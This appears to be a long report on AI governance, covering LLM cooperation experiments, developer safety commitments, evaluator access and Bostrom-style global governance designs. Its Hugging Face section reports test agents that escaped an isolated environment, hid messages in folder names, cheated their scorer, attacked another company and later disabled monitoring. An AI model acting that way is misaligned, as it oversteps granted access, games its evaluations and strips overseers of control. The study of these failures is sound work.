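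Most of the kings drained the pool, though they could have earned almost ten times as much by taking less. They could often work out a sustainable amount. GPT-4o-mini chose one in all 50 questions of a separate quiz, but its pools collapsed almost immediately when one agent was king.

In the successful runs that Borah examined, GPT-4o and o3 kings took little while future rounds remained, then took a large share in the last round. A real actor might have reason to abandon restraint at any time if seizing a resource would gain it more than sharing and also put it beyond punishment.

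### Large and mixed groups

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when many people use AI assistants that compete for the same resource. They note that this already happens on a small scale when programs collecting training data overload small websites. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies for either a selfish user or one who cared about the group, and to turn each strategy into code. A population of 512 simulated users then played in groups and tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more.

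On a scale where 0 is the worst possible result for the group and 100 the best, these were the long-run scores:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-pool resource | 91 | 15 |
| Public good | 65 | 4 |
| Disaster unless half contribute | 57 | 23 |

In the large groups, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish strategies. This is mostly what Hardin would have predicted, since each user's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows. The agents could not talk, identify cheats or punish them, so the experiment leaves out nearly everything that kept order in Törbel or Valencia. Groups of four did better, which is mildly encouraging for cases where only a few actors can commit an irreversible act.

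### Familiar games without real stakes

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about these games. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested whether twelve models responded to the rules they were given or repeated what they had learned. In one game, a player offers another a share of 100 points, and rejecting the offer normally leaves both with nothing. The study instead gave the second player 40 points for rejecting, so a player who wants points should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models used that threshold. In another game, swapping the order of the two options cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Results that depend on option order are weak evidence of how a model would treat a real rival.

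The agents also have nothing real to lose. When an agent starves in Rehm's fishery, the program stops prompting it for decisions. An agent that recognises a famous game might also guess that it is in a test and behave better than it would elsewhere, and these experiments do little to rule that out.

The games are also short, usually 12 to 20 rounds, and behaviour can change over longer periods. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that one model's cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma fell from 99 to 25 percent as researchers showed it more of the game's history, though several other models kept cooperating almost every time. A system of governance meant to last for centuries would build up a much longer history than these games do.

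### Copies of one model

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that each GovSim run uses five copies of the same model. SovSim also uses copies of a single model, four per run. Copies may cooperate only because they think alike. Two copies facing the same choice with the same information will probably either both cooperate or both defect. Cooperation for this reason would not show that they could cooperate with a different system.

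Bin Tareaf studied a game in which 24 agents had to settle on one name from a list of ten. The agents seemed to agree without much negotiation because they all tended to prefer the same names. When each agent saw the list in a different order, seven of the eight models took one and a half to two and a half times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably.

Copies of an AI agent resemble the imagined valleys that all adopt the same pasture rules. A group of copies is less likely than a group of independent agents to include one that misjudges badly, but its members are more likely to all misjudge at once.

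Copies of the same model would also be poor at monitoring each other, since whatever led one to misjudge would probably lead the others to excuse it. Using several models from one company may not solve this. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* found that a model's maker explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability. A faulty update or a badly worded instruction could therefore change the behaviour of many actors on the same day.

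### A more informative experiment

A better experiment would give one agent the power to end the game for everyone, as SovSim does, but let that agent gain by using it. The agents should run on models from different companies, and some should be much more capable than others. In SovSim, the king and the peasants run on the same model, and the king has more power only because the rules grant it.

Preparation to take over the shared pool should last several rounds and be hidden from the other agents. For example, an agent might put part of its income into a project that gives it the whole pool once finished. The others could pay to inspect it and act together to stop the project, at some cost to themselves. Researchers could then vary the lead time, the price of inspection and the gap in capability between agents, and compare one central inspector with several independent ones.

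Showing that AI agents rarely fail would take far more runs than these studies used. If five out of five runs succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. Running that many simulations might be feasible, but simulations cover only the situations that somebody thought to include, and real incidents involving AI agents have already included situations their developers hadn't planned for.

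## Restraint among AI developers and governments in 2025 and 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. The attack and the response to it are part of a larger test of whether competing AI developers can restrain themselves and each other. No common authority governs OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and their competitors in the United States and China.

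Authority over AI development is spread among many smaller bodies. Most leading developers publish safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find one. Non-profit organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous behaviour, as do national institutes in Britain and several other countries. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. The European Union can fine developers. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for discussing incidents, but the agreement doesn't commit either country to any limits.

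### A promise made alone

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development of more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It dropped that promise in February 2026. The news site Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This made the promise conditional, like those of Ostrom's irrigators, who kept the rules as long as most others did. Some condition is reasonable, because a developer that stops alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival. But this condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on whether its rivals are also holding back. The promise therefore lapses in a close race, when restraint would matter most.

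Anthropic published the change, so everyone could see it, but no outside body could penalise the company for it. The change took effect immediately. Anthropic could restore the promise, but that would not undo any progress it had made in the meantime.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The finding comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

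Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show others how to go faster. He may well be right. Village monitors never had this problem, since nobody could learn a better way to steal water from the books of fines in Castellón. METR could at least tell readers that important evidence was missing.

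### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its agents' hacking skills, with the usual safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents were also supposed to work separately. They found that they could leave each other notes in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, give most of the early dates:

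| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with an impossible task finds that it can write files into Artifactory, which other agents soon use as a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory |
| 4 July | Agents overload Artifactory; OpenAI deletes the messages and repairs the system |
| 8 July | Agents rebuild the message board by putting messages in folder names |
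| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and says so publicly the next day |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents were mostly trying to cheat on their test by fooling the program that scored it. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of the assignments, and some gave up their own chance of success for the group's. These agents cooperated much better than most of those in the simulated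 fisheries, but they did so to get around a restraint.

A team at OpenAI noticed on or around 26 May that agents had reached the internet, according to Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. This was more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company later admitted that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its repair on 4 July held for four days. The agents then carried out much of the break-in within 13 hours.

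OpenAI finally responded after an alert about damage the agents were doing to its own systems, which the company described as unrelated to the attack. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion. OpenAI learned that its agents were the attackers only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them because someone had used them in the attack. Hugging Face detected the attack well before anyone could identify the attacker, as often happens with ships at sea.

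Companies could repair most of the damage by replacing passwords and rebuilding servers, but the agents also downloaded private source code, which companies can't make secret again.

For the first four months, OpenAI's main costs were self-imposed. It paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, after another agent got past network controls during training, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. No law required these pauses, which must have been expensive. They are the best evidence in this period that a developer will hold back voluntarily, at least after a scare.

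The first serious outside penalty may come from California. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

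The outside investigators, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, first got two days on OpenAI's premises and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) noted that OpenAI had decided which dates counted as part of the incident. The three had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

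OpenAI has since improved its monitoring. In a report quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company's Confidential Info*, it claims that its current system, which checks the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would probably have been enough time to stop it. In early October, however, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

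All this is fairly good evidence that a loose collection of company staff, victims, non-profits and state officials can uncover a failure and get some of it fixed. But they took weeks or months, and they could do it only because Hugging Face and everyone else were still there afterwards. The evidence doesn't show that anyone would have stopped an irreversible act that took 13 hours. Bonta's count of 80 incidents doesn't settle this either, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that she was not sure there would be another warning before it was too late, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

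### Matching pledges on evaluators

Several developers had already given METR, an outside evaluator, access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose. On 12 September Amodei promised to go further by embedding independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same that day.

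This was the mutual adjustment that polycentric theory calls for, and it happened in less than a day, far faster than any treaty. Within a week, more than a hundred people had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asked that evaluators have full editorial control, take no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the companies they assess.

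The details took longer. As late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to the sources of Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. Anthropic announced its terms with METR ten days later, and OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, nine weeks after the pledge. Here are the terms for one evaluator at each company:

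| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it withholds for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
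| Publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Both evaluators may tell the public how redactions limit their work. Anthropic gives METR the most generous terms it offers. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a lower tier in which evaluators need approval to publish. At OpenAI, METR will examine the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for success. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own safety tests, and Goodfire will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers.

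Critics saw within a day that OpenAI's terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

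OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily, but concluded, it seems fairly, that the terms did not meet the pledge.

The dispute also involved OpenAI's staff. In October the company fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. If employees now think talking to evaluators is dangerous, evaluators may not learn what those employees know, even with generous access to documents.

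Nobody could fine OpenAI for falling short of the pledge, though the company risked some embarrassment and the assessors could have refused the terms. The shortfall is easy to reverse because the next agreement can be broader. Polycentric systems are good at handling this kind of problem. Two companies tried different terms, and outsiders can now press each to adopt whatever works better at the other.

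But the way AI companies choose their monitors is a weakness. Valencian irrigators also had a say over their guards, but no farmer could pick a guard for his own gate, which is something like what each AI company does. Reuters also reports that negotiators discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets but make the companies harder to compare. Nor has anyone settled who should pay for the work, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges.

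### A voluntary accord and a power to fine

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Trump praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

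A voluntary accord can still have some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its four assessments supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. The weak shared standard may therefore have given the company an easier promise to keep.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, test models, and require companies to withdraw them from the European market. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine these companies began in August 2026.

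That power matters only to companies that want European customers. The Act mostly covers models that companies put on the market, but an unreleased research model carried out most of the July attack. And a company that expected to dominate the world economy might consider $1.5 billion a small price.

### One set of rules or many regulators

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, wants enforceable safeguards from the US government. He argued that OpenAI's account of the July attack was the best case against letting companies monitor themselves. METR has asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and interview staff. A binding rule could guarantee that access, which a company can limit to six days when it grants it voluntarily.

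Garrido-Merchán (2026) sees more promise in polycentric governance. In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, he applies Ostrom's design principles to AI and argues for nested institutions in which the people who produce and depend on data, models and computing power govern them together. His examples include data cooperatives and openly licensed models built on public supercomputers. He acknowledges that free-riding and the scarcity of computing power are obstacles. His proposals mostly concern who shares in AI and on what terms, so they offer little help against a developer that already owns its chips and wants to use them dangerously.

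The stronger argument for having many regulators is that one can act when another will not. California went to court over the July attack while the president was praising self-policing. If a single federal agency had held all the power to regulate AI, any restraint it imposed would have depended on a White House that preferred voluntary promises. But several regulators can all lack the same power. Neither California nor the European Union can inspect a laboratory in China, and talks between Washington and Beijing have so far not given either country the right to inspect the other's laboratories.

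## Central authority, several centres, and mixed designs

A single world body could inspect laboratories in China and California under the same rules, which no regulator can do today. Some writers on the long-term future think humanity may need such a body, or may get one whether or not it wants one, but most of them also fear it.

### The case for a single authority

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls (beneficial technologies) and grey ones (mixed blessings). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. It was luck that real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly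 enriched uranium, which are hard to make.

In the imagined world, the secret would have leaked sooner or later, and misuse by a few people would have been enough to cause disaster. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 in a population of eight billion, would destroy a city whatever the punishment. He guesses that halving their number would reduce the risk from such technologies by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether ruining civilisation would take thousands of them or just one.

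Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it is governed. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals inside their borders from causing such devastation, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people have very different motives. Because motives are hard to change, he concludes that general protection requires much better preventive policing and much stronger global governance.

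Controls that cover only some states are inadequate when a single act can cause a catastrophe. If one malicious release could start a pandemic that killed billions, even one state without the necessary controls would be unacceptable, however well it governed itself otherwise. Post-AGI actors may most closely resemble a different case, in which a few states each have a strong incentive to strike first. Better domestic policing does little in that case because the states themselves are the danger.

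He also doubts that governments can wait until they see a black ball. Treaties can take decades to negotiate, but the warning might come only hours or days ahead. During the Cold War, all sides accepted that nuclear war was a real danger but failed to remove it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and says other considerations may outweigh the support it gives to surveillance and world government. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

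*AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research institute Forethought, suggests another way central authority could arise, in which the first project to build AGI becomes a world government by default. Whoever runs the project decides what its AI systems obey. If those systems then improve AI fast enough, the project could disarm every other military, prevent anyone else from building the same technology and take control of resources in space. Other actors would keep only the power it chose to leave them. Forethought calls this speculative because nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such progress would be.

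If this could happen, the terms agreed beforehand matter a great deal. Forethought would rather have a coalition of democracies run the project than a company or a single government, so that the other members can resist if one turns authoritarian. Each country's votes should be weighted but fixed, because voting by population would reward whichever member could create digital citizens fastest. A member with 50 million of the coalition's billion people that doubled its population every year this way would outnumber all the others combined in a little over four years. Countries outside the coalition should get large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, or they might attack the project before it finishes. These safeguards are sensible if a world government arrives anyway, but Forethought doesn't claim they show that one would be desirable.

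### One body whose failure is everyone's

A state with a ruinous economic system eventually loses ground to its competitors. Some of its people leave, technology arrives from abroad, and reformers can point to a neighbour that does better. Bostrom notes that none of this would help under a bad singleton, and that surveillance and mind control might keep it in power forever. Losing these outside corrections would badly harm a long reflection, whose purpose is to find mistakes that the people in charge haven't noticed.

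Merely building the tools of enforcement is dangerous. Bostrom describes a system in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck, software analyses the recordings in real time, and officers respond to anything suspicious. It would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. Governments could build such a system and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but he admits that this would create the means for "turnkey totalitarianism" even if nobody intended to use the system that way.

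*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay from the Foresight Institute, lists further dangers of central authority. Large institutions tend to extend their missions and stifle innovation. Ultimate power in one organisation attracts people ruthless enough to reach the top, and technology concentrated in one place attracts attackers. A single organisation would probably test its AI systems less thoroughly than many competing ones, making it easier for those systems to deceive it.

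As an alternative, the essay proposes building AI the way engineers build some very secure software, where each component gets only the access it needs and a break-in at one doesn't give control of the rest. Personal AI agents might also negotiate agreements that people find too much trouble to work out themselves. The Foresight Institute funds work of this kind. The essay claims only that multipolar futures deserve more attention, and it doesn't estimate which dangers are larger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* addresses a narrower question and concludes that merging Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but it calls this conclusion very uncertain.

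### Whether several powers would stay several

A multipolar order might not last, because competition could gradually favour AI systems that devote all their resources to expansion over those that devote some to helping people. Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, describes a similar process among cultures, in which one way of life spreads until it replaces all the others, without anyone planning it.

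Small differences in growth rates could also end the balance. Suppose the leading power has 40 units of strength and three rivals have 20 each, outweighing it 60 to 40 together. If all four double their strength every 18 months, the rivals can always contain the leader. If the leader doubles every 12 months instead, it becomes stronger than all three combined in about 21 months, so the rivals would have to act before then. Forethought suggests they might threaten war or withhold the parts needed to make advanced chips until the leader shared its AI.

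Coalitions have often restrained a leading power, but usually one that grew slowly enough for its neighbours to notice and respond. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. He bases this partly on the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to nation states and international bodies. That trend is suggestive, but it could stop short of a world authority.

### The unilateralist's curse

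Several powers can also cause a disaster when they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, so the planet cools for everyone. Under this "unilateralist's curse", the most optimistic nation makes the decision, and the more nations there are, the further its estimate is likely to be from the truth.

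In their model, each actor's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error. If each has a probability *p* of mistaking a harmful act for a good one, the chance that at least one of *N* actors makes that mistake is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the act's harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each actor then has about a 16 percent chance of mistakenly judging the act beneficial. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent.

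In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia, reportedly saying they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and stripped large areas of farmland.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors share their information, lower their own estimates of an act's value to allow for the unilateralist's curse, or take a majority vote. Deferring to national law is not enough for acts with worldwide effects, because the country that judges the act most favourably will probably allow it.

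They also concede that following their advice might not have improved history, since much progress came from people who defied nearly everyone around them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. The objection is reasonable against conformity in general, but weak for irreversible acts. Others can refute a dissenter's bad theory, and the few dissenters who are right may benefit everyone for centuries, but wrongly releasing a pathogen is a mistake that no one can correct afterwards.

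### Permits and vetoes

The curse disappears if every actor must agree before anyone goes ahead. Suppose five independent centres judge proposed acts, and each is wrong 10 percent of the time about dangerous and harmless acts alike. The results depend heavily on how many of them have to approve:

| Approval needed | Dangerous act goes ahead | Harmless act blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One central body | 10% | 10% |
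| Any one of five centres | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| All five | 0.001% | 41% |

If any one centre may permit the act, all five must judge correctly to prevent it, which has a 59 percent chance (0.9^5). If all five must approve, a dangerous act goes ahead only when all five are wrong, which has a one in 100,000 chance (0.1^5). Five centres can therefore be about four times as likely as a central body of the same quality to allow a dangerous act, or 10,000 times less likely. Sovereign states mostly operate under the first arrangement, since any state able to launch a probe can currently decide for itself.

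Unanimity blocks 41 percent of harmless acts. That is acceptable for a probe launch during a long reflection, because waiting another century wastes little of the future, but it would be a terrible rule for approving vaccines. Unanimity is also less safe than it looks if people can keep applying. With one dangerous proposal a year for 10,000 years, the chance that at least one is approved is about 10 percent.

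These figures assume that the centres err independently. Suppose instead that all five have a 2 percent chance of being wrong together, perhaps because they rely on the same AI system, and that their other errors are independent. Each centre is still wrong 10 percent of the time, but a dangerous act now gets past all five about 2 percent of the time, 2,000 times as often as before. Adding a sixth centre that used the same system would hardly lower that rate.

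A veto also does not stop an actor that ignores it. If one of the five acts on its own judgment alone, the chance of a dangerous act goes back to 10 percent. If two do so, it is 19 percent. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a nation that wants to take part in a vote but intends to ignore the result. They see reasons to exclude it, including that exclusion might encourage others to comply, but the excluded nation could still act.

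### A short common list

One mixed design forbids a few irreversible acts everywhere and leaves all other decisions to local centres. The powers able to commit those acts would agree on the list, preferably with people who could be harmed by them but could not commit them also having a vote. Each centre would enforce the bans in its own territory, and the others would intervene together if it failed to. Climate policy mostly lacks overarching rules of this kind.

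Bostrom's argument for global governance supports little more than the ability to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly opposes and to settle international conflicts that could devastate civilisation. He doesn't ask for a body that makes states cooperate on everything else.

The list could fail by leaving something out. A ban on launching probes is easy to write down, but in a gradual handover of authority to AI systems, no single step is an obvious violation. The list could also grow. Ramsahoye wants many self-governing communities under a minimal framework that guarantees people's freedom to leave and keeps expansionist cultures in check. But if a community traps its members, Ramsahoye would allow outsiders to intervene, and deciding who is trapped could involve them in its schools, borders and laws. The framework can also stay minimal only if defence is stronger than attack.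 If attack were stronger, Ramsahoye thinks the other communities would have to exclude expansionist cultures or even eliminate them.

### Keys held by several bodies

Joint authorisation builds a veto into the equipment. A launch site, for example, might work only after five independent bodies had each entered a code. The five bodies would decide, and the lock would prevent an unauthorised launch instead of leaving it to be punished afterwards. Bostrom suggests something similar for surveillance. Several independent parties would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision.

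The design fails if someone builds a launch site without the lock, so it still needs inspectors. It also fails if one power can bribe or threaten all the keyholders, which becomes easier if they all depend on that power for their AI.

However, unanimity is the wrong rule for deciding whether to stop someone else's act. If each of five bodies has a 10 percent chance of overlooking real preparations for the act, a response that needs all five will fail 41 percent of the time. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council each hold such a veto, which is why China's reluctance mattered so much in the case of North Korea. Bostrom and colleagues treat these vetoes as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic member decides.

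A better arrangement would require every body to approve an irreversible act, a majority to approve using force to stop one, and only one to request an inspection. This works well unless using force could itself start a nuclear war. Force would then be both an irreversible act and the way to prevent one, and no voting rule handles that case well.

### Overlapping inspectors with a duty to act

In another design, several inspectorates monitor the same sites. Any of them can report a violation, and if a second confirms it, all the members enforce the rule together, as they have promised to do.

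Overlap greatly improves detection as long as the inspectorates' errors are independent, but getting members to respond is harder. Suppose that stopping a violator takes at least three of five members, and each keeps its promise to act 80 percent of the time. About 6 percent of attempted violations will then succeed even if the inspectors detect all of them, because fewer than three members will act. Each member would also prefer that the others take the risk, which is again second-order free-riding.

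The wording of the duty makes a large difference. The North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member take whatever action it considers necessary. A stricter agreement could require members to deposit money that they would lose if they did nothing, or impose trade penalties automatically. But automatic responses are dangerous when the alarm is false or the evidence is fabricated. In 1914, alliances that obliged countries to support one another helped turn a regional crisis into a world war.

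### Whether the enforcer is already a singleton

All three designs face the same objection. An enforcer that can stop a superpower from launching a probe has to be strong enough to overpower it, so it could also tax the superpower or choose its government. The common list would then be a promise by the world's strongest body to use only some of its strength, and that promise might have to hold for thousands of years.

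Bostrom's account of singletons partly supports this, because even an AI system that people hardly noticed and that only guaranteed their security could count as one.

One could accept that such an arrangement is a singleton and argue that it would still preserve most of what is valuable in a polycentric order. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately maintain different societies so that they could learn from each other. But those societies would be protected only as long as the singleton remained good.

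A better reply is that a coalition, unlike a ruler, can use its combined strength only for purposes that enough of its members support. The people of Törbel could together overpower any one household, but only if most households supported doing so. Suppose ten roughly equal powers have banned probe launches, no separate body has an army it can use without them, and it takes seven of them to stop a violator. Seven may well join against a power that is preparing a launch. If someone proposed that they also seize a law-abiding member's territory, several would probably refuse, because their own territory could be seized next.

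This reply depends on the powers being roughly equal. If one of them were stronger than the rest combined, the coalition could not restrain it, and that power would be the enforcer. The reply also fails if the same seven always take the same side, since they would then in effect be a world government.

Enforcers need less strength if they intervene before anyone has the means to commit the prohibited act. Bostrom proposes, for example, that a few closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA for everyone, instead of selling machines that let customers make their own. Inspectors could then cut off a laboratory's DNA supply without needing the strength to defeat an army. This approach, like keeping records of who buys such supplies, works only while buyers cannot make their own.

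A time limit could also make an enforcer less like a singleton. Forethought recommends that any governing arrangement for the first AGI project be explicitly temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after some years. Members could then correct a bad design, but the arrangement could also collapse at each renegotiation. If members renegotiated every 20 years with a 1 percent chance of failure each time, the arrangement would have a 95 percent chance of lasting a century, but less than a 1 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years. Making it permanent would remove that risk, but would also let anyone who captured it keep control indefinitely.
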